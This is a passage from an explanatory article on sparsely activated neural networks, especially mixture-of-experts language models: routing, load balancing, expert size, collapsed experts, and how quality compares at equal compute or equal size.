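# Activating only part of a neural network for each input: compute savings, model quality, reliability and monitoring

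## What does it mean to activate only part of a network?

Sparse activation means using only some of a neural network's parameters for each input. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary ("dense") network computes with all of them every time it runs, while a sparsely activated network leaves most of them unused and selects which ones to use for each small piece of input. Many of the largest language models now work this way. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's summary of its largest model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion (under 4%) are used to process any one word.

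Activating only part of a network is attractive because a developer can add parameters, and with them room for what the model learns, without adding arithmetic per word. People disagree about whether partial activation lowers quality, often because they are comparing the model with different things.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model released by Mistral AI in December 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (93 in Kimi K3), and each layer does two kinds of work.

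Attention lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier mention of a river or a loan. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix to get a longer list of intermediate numbers (14,336 in Mixtral), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another large matrix to return to the vector's original length of 4,096. Each intermediate number is a neuron. Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, a walkthrough for programmers, notes that the feed-forward block accounts for a substantial part of the parameters and computation, which is why most attempts to save work start there. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so if a block doesn't run, the vector passes through unchanged and the computation can continue.

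The parameters are mostly the entries of these matrices. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, so a forward pass, meaning one run of the model over one token, takes about two FLOPs (arithmetic operations on real numbers) per active parameter. For Kimi K3, this comes to roughly 208 billion FLOPs per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 5.6 trillion.

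The number of active parameters is a decent guide to compute for short texts but a poor one for very long ones, because attention also compares tokens with one another, and that work grows with the length of the text without involving extra parameters. DeepSeek-AI estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that with a million tokens of context, its V4-Pro model needs only 27% of the per-token FLOPs of its predecessor V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. A redesigned attention mechanism and lower-precision arithmetic account for the difference.

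Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Models split text into tokens differently, so developers often compare them by loss per byte of text instead. Gaps in this literature are often as small as the one Amazon reported for the base version of its Ergo model, which had a loss of 0.1559 per byte on held-out code, against 0.1564 for a rival, according to Mint in *Amazon launches Ergo*.

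### What a network can skip

Most large models skip experts. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces a layer's single feed-forward block with many feed-forward blocks, the experts, each with its own parameters. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token and runs only the k that score highest (the top-k rule). The layer then outputs a weighted sum,

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x),$$

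where $x$ is the token's vector, $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. Experts outside $S$ do no work for that token. Attention stays shared and always runs.

The word "expert" can be misleading. As Deng points out, the experts' roles emerge during training, may overlap, and need not match a label such as "Python" or "history". The network can send the same word to different experts in different sentences. Each layer has its own experts, so expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next.

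Some methods skip single neurons rather than larger parts of the network. If a neuron's value is zero for the current token, its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero, so a program that can predict the zeros can skip the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Some networks produce many zeros on their own, while in others engineers set every value with a magnitude below a threshold to zero.

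A network can also skip whole layers for some tokens. Each block only adds to a token's vector, so the model can send an easy token past a layer or stop processing it partway through the network.

DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, which saves compute differently from the methods above. It limits which earlier tokens the model attends to, but the attention parameters still run for every token.

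Pruning permanently deletes parameters from a model, and quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which makes it less precise. Both differ from partial activation because an engineer changes the model once, and the changed model is then the same for every input. In an MoE, the choice of what to leave out depends on the token, so the developer has to keep every expert available because the next token may need one that this token didn't.

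A model can combine routing with quantisation. DeepSeek-AI, for example, stores V4's routed experts in a four-bit format. Amazon publishes Ergo in several precisions. The four-bit version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips and the 16-bit version takes sixteen GPUs, but both activate 55 billion parameters per token.

### Three ratios, all of them "sparsity"

A hypothetical MoE has 2 billion parameters that always run (attention and other shared parts) and 64 experts of 0.5 billion parameters each, of which the router picks 4 per token. Strictly, an expert lives in a single layer, so 0.5 billion is the combined size of one expert from every layer.

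- Total parameters: 2 + 64 × 0.5 = 34 billion
- Active parameters: 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 billion
- Activation ratio, active over total parameters: 4 / 34 = 11.8%
- Expert ratio, experts chosen over experts available: 4 / 64 = 6.25%

Processing one token takes about 8 billion FLOPs, compared with 68 billion for a dense model of 34 billion parameters. If the developer doubles the number of experts to 128 and still picks 4, the total rises to 66 billion parameters but the compute per token stays the same, apart from a slightly bigger router. Developers do this in practice. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model of 688 billion parameters, describes raising the number of routed experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 while keeping the number of active parameters at 33 billion.

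The activation ratio is higher than the expert ratio because the shared parts run for every input. For example, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* lists 4 active experts out of 128 (3.1%) but 6 billion active parameters out of 119 billion (5.0%).

Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion (8 × 7) that its name suggests. It runs two of its eight experts at a time, so only 13 billion parameters are active. The other 34 billion belong to the six idle experts, which works out to about 5.7 billion each. The two active experts therefore account for 11.3 billion of the active parameters, which leaves around 1.7 billion for the shared parts of the network. One expert plus the shared parts comes to a little over 7 billion, which is where the "7B" comes from.

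Neuron sparsity is the share of neurons in a feed-forward block whose activations are zero, or are set to zero, for a given token. If 90% of the 14,336 neurons in a Mixtral-sized block were zero, about 1,430 would remain active. Unlike the activation ratio, neuron sparsity is higher when the model does less computation.

All of these are called "sparsity" somewhere. eliebak's *MoE Model Sparsity*, an interactive chart of released models, defines it both as active over total parameters and as selected over total experts. The expert ratio includes shared experts, which some designs run for every token regardless of the router. Kimi K3, for example, picks 16 of 896 routed experts (1.8%) and also runs two shared ones, so its ratio by this definition is 18 of 898 (2.0%). Both definitions give smaller numbers to sparser models, so a model described as having "higher sparsity" has a lower score.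 Other writers use "sparsity 2" to mean that the router picks two experts, and in the pruning literature a "50% sparse" model is one that has permanently lost half of its weights. To interpret a figure like "90% sparse", a reader needs to know which ratio the paper is using.

### Quality loss compared with what?

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes what an MoE gives up as "not accuracy but operational convenience". That may be right, but it can't be judged without knowing what the MoE is being compared with. The example MoE, with 34 billion total parameters and 4 billion active, can be compared with three alternatives.

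An equal-compute comparison matches a sparse model that activates 4 billion parameters per token with a dense model that has 4 billion parameters in total. Both use about 8 billion FLOPs per token, so the comparison isolates the effect of the parameters that the sparse model leaves idle. It suits a developer with a fixed amount of compute.

An equal-size comparison pairs the sparse model with a dense model of 34 billion parameters. Both need the same memory to store at a given precision, but the dense model does 8.5 times as much arithmetic per token. This comparison is useful for people limited by memory, such as someone running a model on one workstation.

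A same-model comparison runs one trained model with the limit and without it. This suits a dense model given a neuron threshold after training, because the original model serves as the control. It suits an MoE much less well. The example model's experts were trained only in groups of four, so running all 64 would not provide a proper control and could easily make the output worse.

The same model can win the equal-compute comparison and lose the equal-size one. Suppose that everyone trains on the same text and the losses come out as follows (these numbers are invented):

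| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 4 billion | 4 billion | 2.40 |
| Mixture of experts | 4 billion | 34 billion | 2.25 |
| Large dense model | 34 billion | 34 billion | 2.10 |

Two authors could report opposite effects of sparse activation from the same three training runs and both be right, because they chose different baselines. The sparse model's loss can be 0.15 better than that of a dense model with the same compute per token, and 0.15 worse than that of a dense model that takes up the same memory.

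The result of the equal-size comparison can depend on whether both models train on the same text. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as a forward pass, or roughly six FLOPs per active parameter. On a trillion tokens, the MoE would use about 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs and the large dense model about 2.0 × 10²³. If the experimenter instead limits both models to the MoE's training compute, the dense model gets only about 118 billion tokens. That is 3.5 tokens per parameter instead of 29, which leaves it badly undertrained, so the MoE might win the equal-size comparison too. A claim about models of equal size is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether they were trained on the same data or with the same compute.

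In practice, comparisons often fit none of the three. Mixtral does about twice the feed-forward computation of its natural baseline, Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company, as Deng observes. This is because each token in Mixtral passes through two experts per layer, and each expert has the same dimensions as a feed-forward block in Mistral 7B. Any advantage Mixtral has is therefore partly due to extra computation. A fair equal-compute comparison would use a dense model of about 13 billion parameters, and an equal-size comparison would use one of 47 billion.

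Comparisons in release announcements change even more factors at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares the base version of a new model, with 552 billion parameters in its main network, to the base version of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. The new model activates far fewer parameters than V4-Pro and performs about as well in the developers' internal tests. It also trained on a more diverse corpus that included more than text. The comparison is good evidence that the new model is more efficient, but almost no evidence of how much a low active count hurts quality, because too much else changed.

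### From six speakers to 896 experts

The idea is a quarter of a century older than the transformer. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described "adaptive mixtures of local experts", in which a gating network learns to weight several small networks so that each comes to handle its own region of the problem. Around the same time John Hampshire and Alex Waibel trained six experts to recognise speech sounds from six Japanese speakers. Five experts each specialised in a different speaker, and the system handled the remaining man's voice by blending the experts for the other three men. These early systems ran every expert on every input, so they saved no computation. From about 2013 Yoshua Bengio and others promoted "conditional computation", a research programme aimed at making networks do only the arithmetic that a given input requires. Noam Shazeer and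 colleagues made this practical at scale in January 2017 with a gate that keeps the top few experts and zeroes the rest. They put it between the layers of an older type of translation model, a few months before the first transformer paper. The Switch Transformer of William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer (2022) then cut the number of chosen experts to one.

The share of parameters used per token has since fallen from more than a quarter in Mixtral to between about 3% and 5% in the large open-weight models of 2026. For most of these models, the figures come from the developers. Mistral AI and Meituan published theirs directly, in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) and *LongCat-2.0*, and the broadcaster CNA reported Meta's when the company released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) also gives figures for Kimi K3, which match Moonshot AI's, and dates the public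 release of the weights to July 26, 2026.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Activation ratio | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47 | 13 | 27.7% | Deng |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 | 42 | 5.1% | CNA |
| Amazon Ergo | 1,100 | 55 | 5.0% | Mint |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 52 | 5.0% | Mistral AI |
| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 4.8% | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
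| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 4.6% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1,600 | about 48 | 3.0% | Meituan |

The ratios in the table are active parameters divided by total parameters, and they are less precise than their decimals suggest because developers do not all count the same things. The total for LongCat-2.0 includes 135 billion parameters in what Meituan calls an N-gram embedding, a lookup table with entries for short runs of tokens that is separate from the experts. Without those parameters, the ratio would be about 3.3%. For Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of the model in the table, eliebak gives 39 billion active parameters for the language model alone and 41 billion with the component that handles images. The active count can also vary by token. In Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Chat*,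 an earlier model with 560 billion parameters, it ranges from 18.6 to 31.3 billion and averages about 27 billion, so the ratio ranges from 3.3% to 5.6%.

The expert ratios are even lower, and they have diverged from the activation ratios. According to news.at, in *Mistral Large 4*, Ergo runs 8 of 256 routed experts and Mistral Large 4 runs 4 of 128, both 3.1%, and each adds one shared expert. Kimi K3's expert ratio is 1.8%. The subtraction used for Mixtral shows roughly why K3's activation ratio is twice its expert ratio. Its 880 idle experts hold about 2,700 billion parameters, or about 3.1 billion each, so the 16 chosen experts hold about 49 billion. The other 55 billion active parameters, more than half, run for every token whichever experts the router picks. If Moonshot AI doubled the number of experts again, the expert ratio would halve, but those 55 billion parameters would still run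 for every token.

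## How does a router pick a fixed number of experts for each token?

A router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by a token's vector gives each expert a score for that token. *Motif 3* (2026), a report by the Korean company Motif Technologies, describes a model with 314 billion parameters. Each MoE layer in that model has 384 routed experts and works on vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its router has about 1.6 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as one expert. The router determines which eight of the 384 experts run for each token.

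### One token, four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and runs two of them per token (k = 2). For some token the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The router turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score $h_i$ and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{h_j}}$$

It keeps the two experts with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. The two survivors add up to less than one, so most designs rescale them over the chosen set $S$, with the formula that *How to Loop MoE* (2026) gives for the renormalised weights:

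$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

| Expert | Score | Probability over all four | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.19 | does not run |
| D | −1.0 | 0.03 | does not run |

Experts A and B then each process the token's vector, and the layer's output is 0.73 times A's result plus 0.27 times B's. C contributes nothing, although its score is almost the same as B's, so a tiny change in the input can replace B with C and change the output abruptly.

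*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), a Google study of how to train these models reliably, skips the rescaling. Doing so here would leave A and B with weights of 0.57 and 0.21. The choice matters most when k = 1, because a single rescaled weight equals 1 whatever the score was, so the router would learn nothing from the model's prediction errors. Many recent models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 independently of the other scores. With sigmoids and rescaling, the same four scores give A and B weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a much more even blend.

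### Why a router left alone uses only a few experts

Training can improve only the experts that run. If experts A and B handle a token, they get a little better at similar tokens, but the calculation doesn't show whether C or D would have done better. A small early lead therefore tends to grow. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a self-perpetuating cycle in which the router favours the better-trained experts and the others fall further behind. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, the router sends nearly every token to the same few experts.

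A router can favor some experts before training starts. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied routers with random parameters and found that how evenly tokens are spread across experts depends on how varied the incoming token vectors are. If the vectors are nearly alike, even a random router gives each expert nearly the same score for every token, so it sends the tokens to the same experts.

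Collapse wastes time as well as parameters, because developers spread the experts of a large model over many chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that wasted parameters and wasted time are separate problems with different ideal solutions. The hardware works best when every expert gets the same number of tokens, but the model may do better if some experts are busier than others, because some kinds of text are more common. Most balancing methods aim for an even load, which helps the hardware directly but helps the model only up to a point.

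### Keeping the load even

The standard remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. In the form that *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls common, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of routing choices that went to expert $i$ in a batch, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With four equally busy experts, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4 and the sum times E is 1. If two experts split all the traffic and all the probability, it is 2. The shares $f_i$ are counts, which training can't adjust smoothly, so it adjusts the probabilities instead, and it pushes hardest on the probabilities of the experts with the most traffic.

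This push can hurt the model because it is unrelated to predicting text. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained models with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Low values let the router collapse, and high values kept the load even but made the model noticeably worse.

Their alternative leaves the training loss alone. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero, and the router picks the experts with the highest $h_i + b_i$. (Wang and colleagues add the bias to the score after the sigmoid, others before it.) After every batch, the training program compares the number of tokens $c_i$ that expert $i$ received with the average $\bar{c}$ and nudges the bias by a fixed step $u$:

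$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

The bias affects which experts run but not their weights in the output. In the four-expert example, suppose B is overloaded, C is underused, and u = 0.001. B's bias falls by 0.001 per batch while C's rises by 0.001, so the 0.1 gap between them closes after 50 batches. From then on, the token goes to A and C, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, calculated using C's original score of 0.9 without the bias.

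Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, each with 64 routed experts of which six run. They measured balance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average:

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i c_i - \bar{c}}{\bar{c}}$$

In the larger model, the busiest expert's load fell from 52% above average with the penalty to 4% with the bias. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, improved from 7.97 to 7.92, a difference of only 0.006 in loss. The bias method balances load much better, but the gain in quality is so small that the method's main benefit is probably that it balances the experts with almost no loss of quality.

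Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, found that a wide range of balancing settings gave similar quality, but that a step of 0.001 lowered quality and made the load less even in layers with 512 or more experts. They suspect that the step is too coarse when so many experts compete. Developers now tend to combine balancing methods. Motif 3, for example, uses biases, a balancing penalty computed over each sequence, random noise in the router that fades during training, and penalty strengths that vary by layer.

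Biases can also grow so large that the experts that run are often not the ones the router scored highest for that token. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined several open models and report that in some layers of Kimi K3, the biases override the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens. Occasionally they promote an expert that the router's scores had ranked below 400th out of 896.

### The router z-loss

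A different penalty, the router z-loss, is easy to mistake for a balancing method. Zoph and colleagues introduced it to deal with rounding errors. Models do much of their arithmetic in a 16-bit format that is coarse for large numbers, and the softmax magnifies small errors. In their example, ten experts have scores of 128 and an eleventh has 128.5. Rounding the last score to 128 cuts that expert's probability from 0.142 to 0.091. The z-loss keeps scores small, where rounding does less harm. For $B$ tokens it is

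$$L_z = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{t=1}^{B} \left( \log \sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{h_j^{(t)}} \right)^2.$$

For the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, the term in brackets is 2.56 and its square is 6.55. Subtracting 2.56 from all four scores would reduce the penalty to zero without changing any of the probabilities, so the penalty does not directly affect whether the load is even.

In Zoph and colleagues' test, four of six runs trained stably without the z-loss. All three runs with it were stable, and quality improved slightly. The other fixes they tried, such as adding noise or limiting the size of updates, also gave three stable runs out of three but reduced quality. Three runs are weak evidence of stability. If each run had a two-in-three chance of succeeding without a fix, as the baseline suggests, all three would succeed about 30% of the time. The evidence that the z-loss doesn't hurt quality at that setting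 is stronger.

A large z-loss coefficient may be harmful. Li, Jin and colleagues trained models of about 50 billion parameters with 512 experts per layer and found that a large coefficient helped the first layers but made the last layer collapse onto a few experts.

### Full experts and dropped tokens

Balance over a whole batch doesn't guarantee balance at every moment, and hardware often needs the number of tokens per expert to be set in advance. Many implementations therefore give each expert a fixed number of places. With 4,096 tokens, 32 experts and one expert per token, an even share is 128 tokens per expert. Developers multiply this by a capacity factor, such as 1.25, to get 160 places. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, 40 of them don't fit. Those 40 skip the expert, and their vectors pass unchanged to the next layer, so the fixed number of experts per token is a maximum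 in models of this kind.

More places mean fewer dropped tokens but more memory and more wasted arithmetic. With a capacity factor of 2, at least half of the places are always empty. Zoph and colleagues found that raising the factor from 1.0 to 1.25 during training improved the loss by 0.011, about an eighth of the improvement from tripling the size of a dense model. When they adapted an already trained model to a set of language-understanding tasks, dropping tokens hardly affected the score, which was 86.5 with 10.6% of tokens dropped and 86.7 with 0.3% dropped.

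Newer software avoids the problem by letting experts process groups of different sizes, so that no token is dropped. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that this "dropless" routing gave a small, fairly consistent improvement in loss, which disappeared at their largest expert counts. The two results are compatible, since a benchmark score is much less sensitive to small differences than a loss averaged over a large body of text.

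### Letting experts choose the tokens

Experts can also select tokens. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), another survey, distinguishes token choice, in which each token gets its k highest-scoring experts, from expert choice, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. If each expert takes the same number of tokens, the load is even without a penalty or bias, but a token may get several experts, one, or none.

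Language models have a serious problem with expert choice. A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token. But if an expert picks the best 100 tokens in a passage, then whether an early token makes the cut depends on the tokens after it, and the early token's routing carries information about them. Wang and colleagues calculated how much. If each token gets K experts on average, a fraction R of the total, the leak can exceed

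$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token in each layer. For 2 experts out of 16, that is 5.6 bits, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in the 32,000-token vocabulary they used takes only 15.

This is a theoretical limit, and a model may not learn to exploit it. To test whether one does, researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with expert choice and varied the size of the pool from which experts picked tokens. With pools of 512 tokens, about a quarter of a training sequence, the loss was abnormally low, by about 10%. Shuffling tokens between pools, which made the leaked information harder to use, removed much of this advantage. A model that has learned to rely on the leak will do worse in use than in training, because the later tokens don't exist yet when it writes text. Most language models therefore use token choice, even though it requires balancing methods.

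### Many small experts or a few large ones?

For about the same compute per token, a layer can run one expert as wide as an ordinary feed-forward block, four that are each a quarter as wide, or sixteen that are each a sixteenth as wide. The developer also has to decide how many experts the router can choose from and whether some should run for every token.

Using many small experts plausibly lets a layer match its computation to each token far more closely, because the router has more combinations to choose from. A Mixtral layer that picks 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible combinations, and a Motif 3 layer that picks 8 of 384 has about 10¹⁶. The rationale for a shared expert, which runs for every token, is that it can hold the knowledge every token needs, so the routed experts don't each have to store a copy.

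*Slicing and Dicing* is the most thorough test of these ideas so far. Li, Rothermel and colleagues trained more than 2,000 language models with 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion total parameters, using about 20 training tokens per active parameter. They define an expert's granularity g as its width divided by the width of the feed-forward block in a comparable dense model. They always run 1/g experts per token, so all models of a given size do the same amount of arithmetic per token. They varied g from 1 down to 1/64 and the number of experts from 2 to 1,024. Earlier studies had usually changed the size and number of experts together, which makes it impossible to tell which matters.

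Adding idle experts lowered the loss wherever they tried it, up to 128 times as many expert parameters as the model used per token. The best size for an expert depended mainly on the number of active parameters:

- With 50 million active parameters, the best experts were between a quarter and a half as wide as the dense block.
- With 110 million, they were between an eighth and a quarter as wide.
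- With 300 million, they were an eighth as wide or narrower.

Within each of these scales, the best expert size hardly changed as the total grew. A developer who wants a bigger model for the same compute should therefore add experts and keep their size roughly the same. Running a single full-width expert did worse than the trend predicted. The researchers suggest that with only one expert active, a token's training signal reaches just one row of the router, so the router can't learn to rank experts against one another.

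A control experiment split a dense block into two, four or eight pieces and ran all of them for every token. This made the model worse. Dividing up the existing parameters therefore does not help by itself, so the benefit of an MoE must come from the additional parameters.

Mixing experts of two sizes in one layer brought no gain either. At every shared-expert size tested, models with a shared expert did about as well as models without one, or slightly worse. Yet Kimi K3, Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and Motif 3 all have shared experts, and other researchers have found them essential. Li, Rothermel and colleagues attribute the disagreement to researchers drawing conclusions from a narrow range of models.

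The largest model in these experiments has 300 million active parameters, compared with 104 billion in Kimi K3. In the models with 50 million active parameters, only 4.6 million of those parameters are in the layers, and the rest are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. All the runs used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps), although the best rate varied with the total number of parameters. In the main results, MoEs usually beat dense models from 50 million active parameters upwards, but in a check with five random seeds at that scale, the MoE did worse, with an average loss of 5.70 against 5.38 for the dense model. This inconsistency is unexplained, and it can't be chance, because the spread between seeds was about 0.02.

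The finding about expert size seems better supported than the one about shared experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (2026) describes separate experiments in which using more experts also worked better than using larger ones at a fixed number of parameters. The designs of large models are roughly consistent with this too. Motif 3's experts are 1,280 neurons wide, about a tenth of the 12,288 in its two dense layers, and with eight routed experts and one shared expert running, the total active width is 94% of a dense layer. Experiments on models with 300 million active parameters probably can't show whether shared experts help at that scale.

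### Experts that run and do nothing

All of these choices assume that an expert does something useful with its share of tokens. In August 2026, Jin and colleagues described models in which this was false for whole layers.

Their main test model had about 60 billion parameters, of which roughly 1 billion were active. Each of its 31 MoE layers had 768 routed experts and one shared expert. The router picked eight for each token, and the bias method kept the load even. They trained the model on about 280 billion tokens. In the lower layers, closest to the input, the norms (overall magnitudes) of the routed experts' weight matrices first grew and then began to shrink, in the worst cases to less than a tenth of their initial values. The shared expert's weights stayed normal. Training and validation loss kept falling as usual, and the balance metrics did not reveal the problem.

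The researchers then masked the routed experts, removing those experts' contribution to the output. Masking all 768 in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality. The router still scored every token, and eight experts still ran for each one, but the layer had in effect become a small dense layer consisting of the shared expert.

Part of the cause lies in AdamW, the algorithm that adjusted the parameters. For each weight $w$, it keeps running averages of the gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss), $m$, and of the squared gradient, $v$. Leaving out some refinements, each step is

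$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} + \lambda w \right).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the step about the same size whether gradients are large or small. The constant $\epsilon$, usually 10⁻⁸, is meant only to prevent division by zero. But gradients in the lower layers had become far smaller than 10⁻⁸. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction is about 0.01 instead of 1, so the weight learns at a hundredth of the normal speed. The second term, weight decay, still pulls the weight towards zero at full strength.

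Jin and colleagues tried reducing $\epsilon$ to 10⁻¹² and, separately, using a different algorithm called Muon. Both changes kept the experts' weights large, but the experts were still not much use and the model did not get correspondingly better at tasks, so small weights appear to be a symptom of another problem. The researchers trace that problem to the first few thousand steps of training. If the upper layers learn to work without the lower experts during that period, the lower experts stop receiving a useful signal and rarely recover.

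Their remedy fits this account. For the first 4,000 of 135,000 training steps, they gave the first MoE layer of a 180-billion-parameter model the extra task of predicting the next token without help from the layers above. This prevented the collapse and raised the model's score by 2.8 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and by 4.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro. Such a brief intervention would be unlikely to have a lasting effect if the early steps were unimportant.

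It is still unclear how common the problem is. The researchers made their 60-billion-parameter model sparser, narrower and deeper than mainstream designs to bring out the failure, and other groups have yet to confirm the result. However, they also report collapsed layers in MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, which they did not train.

Balance metrics miss this failure because they count tokens. *How to Loop MoE* also distinguishes load scores, which describe how many tokens an expert receives, from masking, which measures how much the model depends on that expert. Li, Jin and colleagues describe a related failure in which the load is even but the experts never become different from one another. In early layers, the top-ranked expert and the eighth can have nearly tied scores, so the chosen eight are almost interchangeable with those ranked just below them. They propose adding up the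 output weights each expert receives instead of counting its tokens, which would expose an expert that is often chosen but always with a weight close to zero. This would not necessarily expose a withered expert, since the router can give a large weight to an expert whose output is tiny.

The active fraction also fails to reveal idle experts. By simple division, each expert in the 60-billion-parameter model has about 2.5 million parameters. Suppose, hypothetically, that the routed experts in five of the 31 layers did nothing. The model would have about 50 billion working parameters instead of 60 billion, and about 0.9 billion of its active parameters would be doing useful work instead of 1.0 billion. Counting only working parameters would change the active fraction from 1.7% to 1.8%, even though a sixth of the model was idle, because idle experts drop out of both the active and the total count.

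The active fraction is a good measure of compute, because an expert that contributes almost nothing takes as many FLOPs to run as a useful one. As a measure of how much of the model is really used, it is at best a ratio of two upper limits, since some of the parameters counted in both the active and total figures may contribute little. Masking experts and checking how much performance drops gives a closer estimate, but it can be too low. If two layers can do the same job, removing either one does little harm, but removing both might do a lot. A model that still works after losing any one layer's experts may therefore need most of them.

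## At equal compute, does a smaller active fraction cost quality?

A smaller active fraction mostly doesn't reduce quality at equal compute. In the largest controlled experiments, where every model gets the same training compute, loss keeps falling as the active fraction falls, down to the lowest fraction tested. This holds only if the sparse model can have more total parameters than the dense model it is compared with, and if there is enough fresh text to train it on.

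### Running an equal-compute experiment

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training text. Researchers fit it to many small training runs and then use it to predict larger ones. For dense models the usual form is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the text grows. The constant $e$ remains however large both become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) credits the first such laws for language models to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them in 2022, after finding that the best models balance size and data more evenly.

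With a fixed compute budget, a model with more active parameters must train on fewer tokens. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, 10²⁰ FLOPs is enough to train a model with 500 million active parameters on 33 billion tokens, or one with 250 million on 67 billion. Loss is higher than it could be if the model is so big that it trains on too little text, or too small to make good use of the text it gets. To compare active fractions, experimenters therefore train several model sizes on the same budget at each fraction and compare only the lowest loss from each.

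Comparing models without first finding each one's best balance of model size and training text can reverse the conclusion. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark et al., 2022) trained all its models on the same amount of text and concluded that the advantage of MoEs fades as models grow. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this left the MoEs undertrained, because an MoE's best balance uses more text. Its own fits support this. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best dense model trains on about 22 billion tokens, while the best MoE with 7.8% of its experts active trains on about 34 billion and does a third less arithmetic on each.

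### A loss formula with sparsity in it

For the Apple study *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained models with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98% of their experts inactive, on compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. At every budget, the best model's loss fell as the share of inactive experts rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so the same compute could train them on more text.

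They write $S$ for the share of idle experts, so $1 - S$ is the expert ratio, and add two terms to the dense formula:

$$L = L_{\text{dense}} + c\,(1-S)^{-\lambda} + d\,(1-S)^{-\delta} N^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L_{\text{dense}}$ has the same three terms as before, and $N$ is the total number of parameters.

The first added term shrinks as more experts are inactive, so it isn't a penalty for sparsity. The fitted $\lambda$ is negative (−0.17), which makes the term 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.17.

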